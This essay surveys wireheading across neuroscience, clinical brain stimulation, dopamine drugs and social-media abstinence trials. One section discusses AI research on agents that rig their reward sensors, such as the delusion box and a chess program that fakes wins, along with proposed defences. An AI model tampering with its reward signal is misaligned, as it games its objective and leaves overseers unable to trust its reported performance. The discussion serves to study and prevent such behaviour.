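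### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes treats the desire for one's own reward signal as largely a question of degree. Someone with a *weak wireheading drive* wants a higher reward signal, other things equal, while someone with a *strong wireheading drive* wants nothing else. The nearest human equivalent is the desire to feel good, although Byrnes doubts that pleasure and the reward signal are exactly the same. Almost everyone wants to feel good but also cares at least a little about something else.

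Byrnes would expect people to have a weak drive to seek the good feeling of reward, because of how desires form. When an unexpected reward arrives, whatever the person is thinking about gets the credit. Sometimes that is the feeling itself, which they then come to desire, and at other times it is food or a friend. The drive would be strong only if nothing except the feeling ever got credit, which is very unlikely, and absent only if the feeling never got any, which is also unlikely.

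Two features of learning help keep the drive to seek one's own reward signal weak. First, credit may go mainly to what came just before the surprise, and the reward signal itself comes slightly too late. Second, the predictor learned first keeps the credit, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward. Years later they learn that certain signals in their brain predict the same reward, but the sweets already predict it, so the brain signals never become attractive. This is the blocking effect that Redish expected drugs to defeat. It works well against the *idea* of wireheading but should do little against an actual electrode, because the first pulse comes as a surprise and produces its own prediction error.

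People also mind some changes to their desires much more than others. Byrnes wouldn't care if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would care very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A person who knows that their desires can change therefore has a motive to guard the ones they endorse. An addict who sincerely wants to quit still has this motive, and so doesn't have a strong wireheading drive, no matter how much of the day the drug takes up.

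A weak drive can still do harm because it is enough to make someone accept any pleasure that they seem able to have without sacrificing anything else they care about. People easily overlook losses that arrive late or in small amounts.

### Rewards that shrink as needs are met

A hungry person wants the first slice of bread more than the fifth. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built this into the definition of reward. The body has a set point for each thing it regulates, such as water or glucose. For a single such thing:

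need = |set point − level|^(n/m)

reward = need before − need after

The exponents n and m control how steeply need rises with the deficit. With n = 4 and m = 2, need is the deficit squared. Suppose the set point is 10, the level is 4 and each portion of food adds 3. The need starts at 6² = 36. The first portion raises the level to 7 and cuts the need to 9, so the reward is 27. The second raises the level to 10 and cuts the need to 0, so the reward is 9. A third would overshoot to 13 and raise the need back to 9, for a reward of −9, so the animal does better to stop after two.

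When an animal has several needs at once, the formula raises each deficit to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the total. If the animal is also 6 short of something else, its first portion of food gives a reward of about 14 instead of 27. This fits the evidence that strong needs suppress others, as when hunger reduces sexual behaviour.

An animal gains no extra reward by starving itself in order to enjoy eating. Falling from 10 to 4 loses 36 units of reward, and climbing back earns 36. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the animal loses overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as the animal discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of its needs. An animal that obeys this rule can pursue only reward and still remain healthy.

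However, the rule has a weak point because digestion is slow, so the animal has to estimate from taste how much a mouthful will reduce its need. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered it straight to their stomachs. When water came by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount whatever the mixture. They had therefore used taste to learn what to do, but stopped according to how much water was in their bodies. Saccharin misleads the animal because its taste suggests a benefit it doesn't provide.

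Salt gives a closer test. Rats normally avoid very salty water but drink it eagerly when they are short of sodium. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tuned simulated rats to match how little potassium salt real sodium-starved rats drink when sodium is also available. The simulated rats' dopamine responses to salt then rose with deprivation and fell with satiety, as they do in real rats. The dopamine result is better evidence for the model than the drinking, because the researchers had not tuned the model to dopamine. Sodium-starved rats also drink lithium chloride as readily as table salt, because the two taste alike to them, even though lithium doesn't correct the shortage.

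The rule fits less well with Berridge's example of dogs that kept eating despite getting all their calories through a vein. Their need for energy was close to zero, so by this rule each meal should have been mildly unpleasant.

### How a reward escapes the brake

To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T, a bonus from very palatable food that doesn't depend on need:

reward = need before − need after + T

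The same formula can describe an electrode. Its current adds T but no food, so the level stays the same and the two needs cancel out. In the table, T is 15 for both the tasty food and the current, and the animal again starts at a level of 4.

| Portion or pulse | Plain food | Tasty food | Current alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 42 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 24 | 15 |
| 3 | −9 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | −27 | −12 | 15 |

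Tasty food makes an animal eat slightly too much, but fullness still stops it, only later. Electrical brain stimulation has no such limit, because a pulse never changes the level that the body measures, so the hundredth pulse is as rewarding as the first.

Metoyer's simulated agents bypassed the brake another way, by pressing a button that reset their needs to zero. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, an animal that could falsify its own sensor's reading like this would receive a reward of 36 without relieving its hunger.

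The table also implies that a very hungry animal should prefer food to a moderate current, at least for the first portion. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017) gives some support for this. When five rats on restricted food could choose between half a second of current and one or two sugar pellets, they either preferred the sugar or had no preference. In separate tests, though, the rats worked more consistently for current than for sugar, presumably because current didn't fill them up. The choice test was small and didn't include well-fed rats, so it doesn't show whether the lower rows of the table, which cover animals that have eaten, are right.

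Whether electrical stimulation of the brain escapes the body's control depends partly on exactly where the current enters. *Clinical Trials Required to Assess Potential Benefits and Side Effects of Treatment*, a review of the hormone leptin as a treatment for anorexia, describes animal experiments that stimulated neighbouring points in the brain. At five sites, hunger made stimulation more rewarding, and leptin, which signals that the body has fat in reserve, made it less so. At some nearby sites, hunger made no difference. This variation makes it harder to generalise from a single patient or rat.

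### Do social drives have a brake?

Some of the hormones that regulate hunger also act on dopamine neurons: ghrelin, which signals hunger, excites them, while leptin and insulin, which signal plenty, inhibit them. The wish to be liked is harder to trace to particular signals. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn set points for money, professional status and even moral worth, and act to reach whichever matters most at the time. If they are right, approval, like food, should become less rewarding once a person has enough of it.

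But a learned set point can presumably also move. Someone who wants 1,000 followers and has 700 is 300 short. If they reach 1,000 and now want 1,300, they are 300 short again, and if the target keeps rising like this, success will never reduce their drive. Whether feeds work like this is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the rule for food.

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (2023), AI researcher Beren Millidge applies the idea of a brake to mood. People who get a promotion or lose one tend to return to roughly their usual level of happiness. Millidge compares this to hunger and calls such mechanisms "hedonic loops", control systems that raise and lower desires to keep some quantity within bounds. They must be simple and very old, since even insects have them.

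These loops can change what an animal wants without new learning. Animals that have always disliked very salty water will go straight for it the first time they are short of salt. Millidge suggests that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights the values by current need. If a cracker has a learned value of 4 for its energy and 6 for its salt, an animal that needs only energy values it at 4. When the animal runs short of salt, the weight on salt rises from 0 to 1, and the animal immediately values the cracker at 10.

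Millidge describes the loops as one of the brain's main defences against wireheading, with "surprising but partial success". People with bulimia partly satisfy their hunger by eating, then vomit, so they absorb few calories. Severe depression seems to prevent the usual return to normal mood. Millidge also expects that many people would remove their own loops if they could, to feel pleasure without building up tolerance. Even a weak wireheading drive would be enough, as long as removing them didn't seem to threaten anything else they cared about.

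Boredom is a related defence. Tomasik (2014) argues that without boredom or diminishing returns, a simple learner that found one good source of reward might exploit it until it died of exhaustion or thirst. But boredom depends on repetition, as with the gull chicks that lost interest in the red patch, so a feed with new posts every hour is less likely to cause it.

### Agents that choose delusion

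Some formal results seem to contradict these theories. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave idealised agents access to a "delusion box", which let them alter their own observations. They showed that agents designed to maximise reward would use it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogue of Olds and Milner's electrode, because in both cases an action raises the reward without achieving anything else.

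Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it plays honestly with a 60% chance of winning, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it rigs its sensor to always report 1, its expected reward is 1, even though it forfeits the game. A reward-maximiser therefore rigs the sensor. A program that assigns the same scores to the actual state of the board, which Everitt and Hutter call a utility agent, expects 0.2 from playing and −1 from rigging the sensor, so it plays chess.

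These results are compatible with Byrnes's and Turner's arguments. The reward-maximiser in the results calculates the reward from every option, including options it has never tried, and chooses on that basis. In the earlier example, it would assign the button a value of 60 before ever pressing it, whereas Byrnes's planner would assign 0 because it relies on learned values and has no experience of the button yet. The formal results show what a creature would do if it chose by predicted reward. Many people know what cocaine does and feel no pull towards it, which is evidence that humans mostly don't choose this way.

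Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is an agent whose goals refer to its model of the world instead of to its reward. He writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now. This foresight requires a fairly accurate model. Hibbard points out that someone with an inaccurate model, such as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, has a simpler problem than wireheading. With indirect targeting, though, an inaccurate model is probably the usual problem, since few people who open an app can foresee how it will change their habits.

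A utility agent also needs someone to write down its goals, which is hard if the goal is something like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about a goal it doesn't yet know. This alone doesn't make the agent better than an ordinary reward-maximiser, because it could fake the evidence and conclude that it had done very well.

Everitt and Hutter let the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe afterwards match the rewards it would expect from its current beliefs about the goal. Suppose a chess program has no idea which positions are good and gives rewards of −1, 0 and 1 equal chances. If it rigged its sensor, it could predict a reward of 1 with certainty instead of one chance in three, so the restriction forbids rigging. Everitt and Hutter compare using an unrigged sensor to opening a fridge. Seeing milk should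 change your mind about whether there is milk, but deciding to look should not. Rigging the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes, because you know you will see milk whether or not there is any in the fridge.

Under this restriction, the observed reward provably does not affect the agent's calculation, which depends only on the expected state of the world. The proof covers an agent that acts once, and the paper leaves open how to give an agent suitable beliefs.

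According to Tomasik, people refuse the experience machine for similar reasons. Tomasik's version of the machine also makes users believe that their families are happy. Tomasik imagines a parent who gives their own happiness a weight of 1 and each child's a weight of 0.5. Suppose the parent's happiness is 5 and each of their two children's is 6, for a total of 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. The machine would raise the parent's happiness to 10 but lower each child's to 0. Before entering, the parent would score life in the machine at 10, and so refuses. Once inside, the parent would believe that the children were still at 6 and would score the same life at 16.

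With these numbers, a parent deciding beforehand would still choose a machine that raised the parent's happiness to 12. Caring about other people makes wireheading less attractive but does not rule it out.

Foresight of this kind explains refusal well, but it doesn't explain relapse. Someone who has quit a drug knows from experience what it does to them, and may judge it exactly as Hibbard does and still take it again. In the first example, this person would be someone who has already pressed the button many times. Deciding that the walk is better doesn't erase the button's high learned value.

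## Electrodes in reward circuits of animals and people

James Olds found the first real version of the button in these examples in the early 1950s, when he missed the part of a rat's midbrain where he meant to put an electrode. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, tells the story partly from Olds's own retellings, which Norgren heard as a student in Olds's laboratory. Olds was a psychologist with little experience of surgery. He let the rat wander on a table top and sometimes switched on the current when it was in a particular corner. The rat kept returning to that corner, and when Olds began switching on the current somewhere else, it went there instead. Other scientists had already stimulated some of the same regions in cats, and had even made cats purr, but they weren't studying learning and missed the effect.

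### Rats that worked for current

Olds and Milner moved the experiment into a box where the rat could switch on the current itself (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954). *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain pressed a pedal. Each press gave at most half a second of current.

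| Position of electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Any position, with no current | about 5 after the first hour |

A rat in a small box might press a pedal compulsively without really seeking the current, so Olds also put hungry rats in a maze with a pedal at the end. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They evidently remembered the current overnight and went looking for it. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food put up with for a meal.

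In later experiments, rats ran uphill and leapt over hurdles to get the stimulation, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022). The paper also recounts an unpublished story about a macaque that gripped its stimulation switch so hard that the experimenter couldn't get it back. A mechanic at the air-force base eventually solved the problem with a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear.

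Keramati and Gutkin's rule implies that an animal should never tire of electrical stimulation. This was true of some of Olds's electrodes. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode further forward pressed about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session and still only about 1,000 times when it had 24 hours.

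The body's needs also affected pressing at some sites. One rat pressed three times as often when hungry, though only at a low current. A castrated rat with an electrode in a different region pressed only when it had received testosterone. Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022), in *Seeking motivation and reward*, say there is no evidence that homeostatic mechanisms regulate brain stimulation reward. That seems too strong given Olds's results, which suggest that some electrodes activate a particular drive, and that whatever normally limits that drive also partly limits the pressing.

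### When rats starved

The best-known claim about these rats is that they starved themselves for current. It rests on experiments such as *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation on bar pressing for food* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965), in which rats could press a lever for food during only one hour a day. When a second lever offered current to the hypothalamus in the same hour, some rats spent the hour pressing for current and starved.

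The result required an electrode site where stimulation was strongly rewarding and a schedule that made rats give up eating time to get it. In 1964, Valenstein and Beer gave rats round-the-clock access to food, water and stimulation, and the rats kept eating and maintained their weight. In a study by McMurray and colleagues, hungry rats didn't prefer stimulation to sugar.

A single hour also gives the urge for more stimulation little time to fade. In an experiment that Pallikaras and Shizgal describe, thirsty rats could run to one arm of a maze for water or to the other for brain stimulation. They chose stimulation if they had just received some for free, but chose water if the experimenters made them wait long enough first. Each press therefore makes the next one more likely, and a rat that starts its feeding hour on the stimulation lever may never switch to the food lever.

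When rats have to hold down a lever for longer to earn each burst of current, they spend less time doing it and more time resting, grooming or exploring. So the starvation experiment shows how strong the pull of stimulation can become under scarcity, but an animal with free access to current doesn't necessarily stop looking after itself.

### Natural and unnatural signals

An electrode excites everything near its tip, so we can't tell which signal Olds's rats were working for. Researchers can now make chosen neurons respond to light and activate only those. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) did this with the dopamine neurons that signal prediction errors in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*. These neurons fire about 10 to 20 times a second during a natural prediction error. Six rats could earn a one-second burst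 at 20 pulses a second, and five others could earn a burst at 50, which is above the natural range.

Both groups learned to press when one press earned one burst. The requirement then rose to an average of five presses, and later ten. The 50-pulse rats worked about as hard for the light as for sugar pellets, but the 20-pulse rats largely stopped pressing for the light while continuing to press for sugar.

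The slower burst still worked as a teaching signal. In other rats, it overcame blocking when the researchers delivered it with an expected food reward. So a signal can teach an animal what to pursue without being something the animal will do much to get. This is close to what we would expect from Turner's argument about reward, and it suggests that direct wireheading gets much of its power from driving neurons beyond their natural range. A feed or a sweet drink acts through the senses, so it presumably can't make these neurons fire as fast as a laser can. The groups were small, but the researchers replicated the 20-pulse result in new rats.

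### Heath's patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleagues at Tulane University began putting electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients in the 1950s. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. He had a lever and a button that each stimulated one site, and the researchers kept changing which site each one stimulated. The article presents the experiment as a clear example of mind control.

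In the same year, Heath described two patients who could stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons (*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, 1963). He concluded that patients will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient pressed most often to stimulate a site in the thalamus that made him irritable. He felt that the current had almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it. The other said that one button made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm. The orgasm never came, and his frantic pressing sometimes left him frustrated and nervous.

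Heath's most notorious patient was a young man known as B-19. Heath implanted electrodes to treat the man's depression, suicidal thoughts and drug abuse, but also to try to make him heterosexual. As part of that attempt, the researchers hired a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory. This was an abuse of a suicidal patient who depended on his doctors. The evidence is also weaker because Heath hoped for a particular result and we rely mostly on his descriptions.

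Accounts of how often B-19 pressed range from roughly 900 to 1,500 times in a three-hour session. Even 1,500 presses come to only 500 an hour, about a tenth of the rate of Olds's rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus. B-19 reportedly protested when the researchers disconnected the device, so it had clearly made him want more stimulation. There is no good evidence that it changed what he valued, although Heath was trying to do something close to that.

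### A patient with her own control

The most detailed human case of compulsive self-stimulation came from pain treatment. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus. She could operate the stimulator herself and found that it produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she used it all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current.

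She kept this up even though the current had unpleasant effects. When the researchers tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and numb, and her verbal abilities got worse.

At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator away, then soon demanded it back. On the four-degree scale, the device had captured her time and her wanting, and reorganised her days. Her pleas to her family suggest that it hadn't captured her endorsed values, or at least not permanently. In this she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. One case shows that this is possible, as Portenoy and colleagues point out, but not how often it would happen if more people could control their own stimulation.

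### Did the electrodes give pleasure?

In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) re-examined the human reports and concluded that most of the electrodes probably produced wanting and little or no liking. They doubt that stimulation produced the bliss most people still associate with wireheading, though Olds had called the sites he found "pleasure centers".

Heath wrote that B-19's electrode gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. Berridge and Kringelbach reply that Heath never quotes him saying that the current felt pleasant, or describes him reacting as though it did. The current also made him want sex more, and want more current, but it never satisfied him in place of sex. Similarly, stimulating the hypothalamus of rats in one experiment made them eat at least four times as much as normal, but they licked their lips no more at a sweet taste and sometimes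 gaped as if it were bitter.

More recent patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region rich in dopamine, provide better human evidence because their doctors asked about liking. The patients reported no liking and usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. But while it was on, one man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went to see it the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again. She had last enjoyed it 12 years earlier, before her depression.

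Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people can mistake intense wanting for pleasure, because the wanting makes everything around them seem more attractive. In his final publication, Olds wrote that it was still unclear whether all these sites shared anything like pleasure.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this rereading. The lack of a quotation describing pleasure is weak evidence that a patient felt none, and Portenoy's patient did report erotic sensations. The rats' facial expressions were reactions to sugar during stimulation, so the current itself may still have felt good. The accumbens patients were severely depressed, and clinicians chose their settings. They weren't pressing a button hundreds of times, so their reports can't settle what B-19 felt. If a patient who says "this feels good" may be confusing wanting with liking, it is hard to see what any patient could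 say that would count against the theory.

Berridge and Kringelbach accept a third possibility, that the current can relieve distress. Kringelbach has seen chronic pain patients improve dramatically when their stimulators were switched on. A depressed or suicidal patient might press the button for the same relief, without feeling anything a contented person would call pleasure.

Telling relief apart from liking and wanting takes an experiment. Patients could separately rate how good they feel and how much they want more stimulation, without knowing whether the current is on. Until someone does this at several sites, wanting without much liking is the best description of most published cases. Berridge and Kringelbach themselves leave open whether some electrodes also cause pleasure.

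### Stimulation as a treatment for depression

Surgeons now put electrodes in reward pathways to treat depression that other treatments haven't helped. One target is the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres between the midbrain and the front of the brain. Rats press a lever especially vigorously to get current there, so if any modern treatment created wireheads, we might expect it to be this one.

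The two trials in the table are *Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression* (Coenen, Bewernick and colleagues, 2019) and *A longitudinal study on deep brain stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle* (Fenoy, Schulz and colleagues, 2018). Both measured depression on a scale from 0 to 60.

| | Coenen and colleagues | Fenoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 6, of whom 5 finished |
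| Sham comparison | Real or sham stimulation for 8 weeks, chosen at random | Sham stimulation for everyone for 4 weeks |
| Result of the comparison | No distinguishable difference | Scores fell 28% before treatment began |
| Longer-term result | Average score of 12.9 over 12 months, down from 29.6 | Scores more than 70% lower in 4 patients after a year |
| Signs of a "high" | No euphoria; one patient mildly manic for 3 days | Average mania scores stayed close to zero |

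The long-term improvements are large for people who had already tried so many treatments. Coenen and colleagues' patients had taken an average of about 19 antidepressants each. But patients in both trials improved before they received any treatment current. In Fenoy and colleagues' trial, scores fell by 10 points during the sham period and by another 5 in the first week of real stimulation. The insertion of the electrode, hope, and weekly attention from a psychiatric team may all have contributed. Most of Coenen and colleagues' patients also changed their medication during the year.

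Trials at other brain targets have had mixed results. According to Coenen and colleagues, two company-sponsored trials stopped early because an interim analysis suggested they wouldn't succeed. A third trial, in which doctors spent months adjusting each patient's settings before comparing real stimulation with sham, did find a difference. Most patients got worse so quickly without current that the doctors had to switch it back on within days. Pallikaras and Shizgal conclude that, as of 2022, the longer randomised trials of medial forebrain bundle stimulation hadn't shown a clear advantage over sham.

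Coenen and colleagues list no compulsive use among their adverse events. One patient left the trial after misusing a stimulant drug, but the researchers judged the misuse unrelated to the stimulation. The findings are reassuring about the treatment but provide little evidence about wireheading because, unlike Olds's rats and Portenoy's patient, these patients did not control their own current. Clinicians chose its level, and it ran continuously.

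The patients seem to have felt something more like wanting than bliss. During test stimulation in the operating theatre, those who later responded to Fenoy and colleagues' treatment made more eye contact, talked more and reported energy and motivation, which may be exactly what a depressed person lacks. The woman who wanted to go bowling had that desire because of an electrode, but she had also had it before her illness. She would probably be glad of the desire if she were told everything that had caused it.

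For comparison, stimulant drugs raise dopamine and lift mood quickly, but the effect is short-lived. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that one company dropped its plans to market a stimulant as an add-on treatment for depression after two large trials failed. These failures suggest that raising dopamine is not enough to make people lastingly happy.

### Compulsions from dopamine drugs

Far more people take Parkinson's drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors than have brain electrodes, so we can estimate how often the drugs lead to compulsions.

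In a 2010 study, Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease. At least one of four compulsions (gambling, sexual behaviour, shopping or binge eating) affected 17.1% of those taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of the others. In the whole group, 5.0% had a gambling problem and 3.5% had compulsive sexual behaviour. The patients weren't assigned the drugs at random, so the gap could partly reflect other differences between them. But the compulsions fade at lower doses, which suggests that the drugs cause many of them.

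Berridge and Kringelbach add that these patients typically don't report intense pleasure from what they feel driven to do. No one can fully explain why one patient fixates on slot machines and another on a hobby. The drug raises wanting in general, and patients' history and surroundings seem to determine what they fixate on.

Berridge and Kringelbach describe a woman who had an electrode near her subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. When doctors first switched on the current, she behaved as though she were in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. She then went on binges of buying clothes. As stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile, and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money. Strong wanting can apparently stop being pleasant and turn into suspicion or fear.

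These cases reach the third degree of hijacking, since someone who gambles away their savings has reorganised their life around the compulsion. The compulsion is unlikely to have replaced their endorsed values, because it usually fades when the dose is reduced. More than four in five patients on the drugs had none of the four compulsions.

### Why direct wireheading is hard

Surgery is the most obvious obstacle. Two of Coenen and colleagues' 16 patients developed infections around the implanted pulse generator, and few healthy people would take that risk out of curiosity. But this is an engineering problem, and focused ultrasound can reach deep brain structures through an intact skull. In 2025 a team from University College London and Oxford used a helmet with 256 ultrasound sources to alter activity in a small visual relay deep in volunteers' brains. Other researchers have aimed ultrasound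 at the nucleus accumbens of people with opioid addiction, hoping to reduce their cravings. Neither team was trying to produce pleasure, but the same equipment could presumably be aimed at other targets.

Stimulating only the right fibres is also hard. In rats, the medial forebrain bundle has at least 50 components. Current affects fibres passing through the site as well as the cells there, as *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward and decision making* points out. In Coenen and colleagues' trial, the current spread to a nerve that controls the eyes. All 16 patients had blurred vision or a squint at some point, which limited how far the doctors could turn up the current.

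The fibres that current excites most easily may not be those of dopamine neurons. In their companion paper, *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022), Pallikaras and Shizgal explain that dopamine neurons have thin, slow fibres without an insulating sheath. Measurements of how quickly the rewarding signal travels point to faster, insulated fibres. Drugs that boost dopamine also have different effects on how rats work for electric current and how they work for light on dopamine neurons. Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore think that the signal has at least two separate routes that join later on, rather than simply passing from the insulated fibres to dopamine neurons, as researchers had long supposed. Making neurons light-sensitive lets researchers choose which fibres to stimulate in rats, and could do so in people if gene therapy became safe and acceptable enough.

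Producing liking is harder than producing wanting, because there is no single pleasure centre to stimulate. The hotspot in a rat's nucleus accumbens takes up about a tenth of the structure, and a second hotspot lies in the neighbouring ventral pallidum. Injecting opioids into either hotspot can double a rat's signs of liking for sugar, but it does not increase liking if researchers block the opioid response in the other. Further back in the accumbens is a "coldspot", where the same opioids halve the signs of liking.

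A human hotspot is probably large enough for surgeons to target. Berridge and Kringelbach estimate that one might be about a cubic centimetre, if it scales with the brain, and surgeons routinely hit smaller targets. The chemistry is a bigger obstacle, because dopamine doesn't increase liking even in a hotspot, and exciting one indiscriminately might only produce more wanting. But early experiments with light in the ventral pallidum doubled the signs of liking, which suggests that a device able to pick out the right cells could increase liking without drugs.

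These experiments mostly measure how much an animal likes a sweet taste, so a hotspot may mainly amplify pleasure from other sources rather than produce it. However, rats come to prefer places where they have received opioids in the accumbens hotspot, so the injections seem to have some appeal even without sugar.

A site's effect can also depend on the surroundings. Blocking one type of signal in the accumbens makes rats eat eagerly if the injection is near the front and behave fearfully if it is near the back. In a quiet, familiar room, the region that produces eating expands. Under bright lights and loud rock music, it shrinks, and some sites that had produced desire produce fear instead. An implant with fixed settings could therefore feel quite different at home and at a party. A device that monitored the brain and adjusted itself might compensate if its designers knew what to monitor.

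The brain may also adapt. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the opioid systems behind liking can become less responsive with repeated drug use. Better hardware wouldn't prevent this and might speed it up by stimulating the system more effectively. Of all the obstacles, adaptation and the dependence on surroundings seem the most biological, although neither is necessarily permanent.

The limits that clinicians set are a matter of policy. Doctors choose the current, check for mania and usually don't give patients a button. A patient, company or government with other aims could choose differently. A device can make someone want more stimulation, whether or not they enjoy it, without any of the advances in this list. This happened by accident to Portenoy's patient, who had a device built with 1980s technology and a dial she could turn herself.

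## Randomised experiments on giving up social media

Researchers can run large randomised experiments by paying people to stop using social media, with chance deciding who gives up an app and who keeps it. Random assignment matters because unhappy people may use an app more, which would make the app look harmful even if it weren't. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) also tried the usual non-experimental methods on their own data. The resulting estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

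### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Two of the same economists had already run a smaller experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users spent about an hour less a day on Facebook, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the control group. A gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the population past about four people in every hundred. People who felt worse at the start gained more.

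The 2025 study was about 20 times larger and took place in the weeks before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so that everybody knew they were in a study about leaving. The results therefore show the effect of five extra weeks away. Before and after, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

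| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Less time on the app itself | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Less time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day | No clear change |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Group with the largest improvement | People aged 35 and over | Women aged 18–24 (0.111) |

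These effects are small, equivalent on average to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Instagram result also isn't statistically significant once the researchers correct for the many other outcomes they tested, and they hadn't planned the table's age and gender comparisons in advance.

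People mostly spent the time they saved on other apps. Those who quit Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of replacing one feed with several others. It also excluded people who wanted more than $25 a week to quit, and these may be the most attached users.

### Blocking the mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, made switching apps much harder by asking 467 adults to install software that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked. A comparison group did the same later. In the group that went first, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended.

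The benefits look far larger than those of leaving Facebook. Participants' sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. Symptoms of depression fell by 0.56 on a standardised scale, which Castelo and colleagues describe as more than antidepressants typically achieve. People also spent more time exercising, outdoors and with others in person, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. These changes could explain why blocking everything helped more than blocking one app.

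But the 0.56 isn't comparable with the 0.06 for Facebook, because it divides the average change by how much the *changes* varied, not by how much people differ in depression. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.8, 0.56 on this measure is about 0.35 on the usual one. The result is also hard to compare with those for antidepressants, because drug trials use a placebo and people notice when they lose their mobile internet. The participants knew what the study was about, as Ferdinand points out in an article on the trial, and may have expected to feel better.

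Only 57% of participants installed the blocking app and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Those who kept the block for at least ten days had better attention and mental health than the others before the study began. So the people who found it hardest to stop probably contributed least to the evidence on the effects of stopping.

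### The dispute over small averages

Several teams have pooled the results of such trials and reached different conclusions. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), by Burnell and colleagues, combined 32 trials with 5,544 participants and found a small benefit that varied considerably between trials. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covered only complete abstinence. According to PsyPost, it found that quitting had no significant effect on pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions or life satisfaction, and that breaks of nearly a month did no better than a single day. But *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025), which pooled ten trials with 1,491 people, found an improvement in depression symptoms.

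The trials may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. A break could relieve depression without making people feel more joy. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* makes this objection to a pooled analysis by Christopher Ferguson, who found no significant effect. It argues that the benefit appears in trials that measured mental health and in those lasting several weeks. However, it's easy to find such a pattern by sorting trials after their results are known. The largest trial of several weeks did find a benefit, consistent with the critique, but it was only 0.06.

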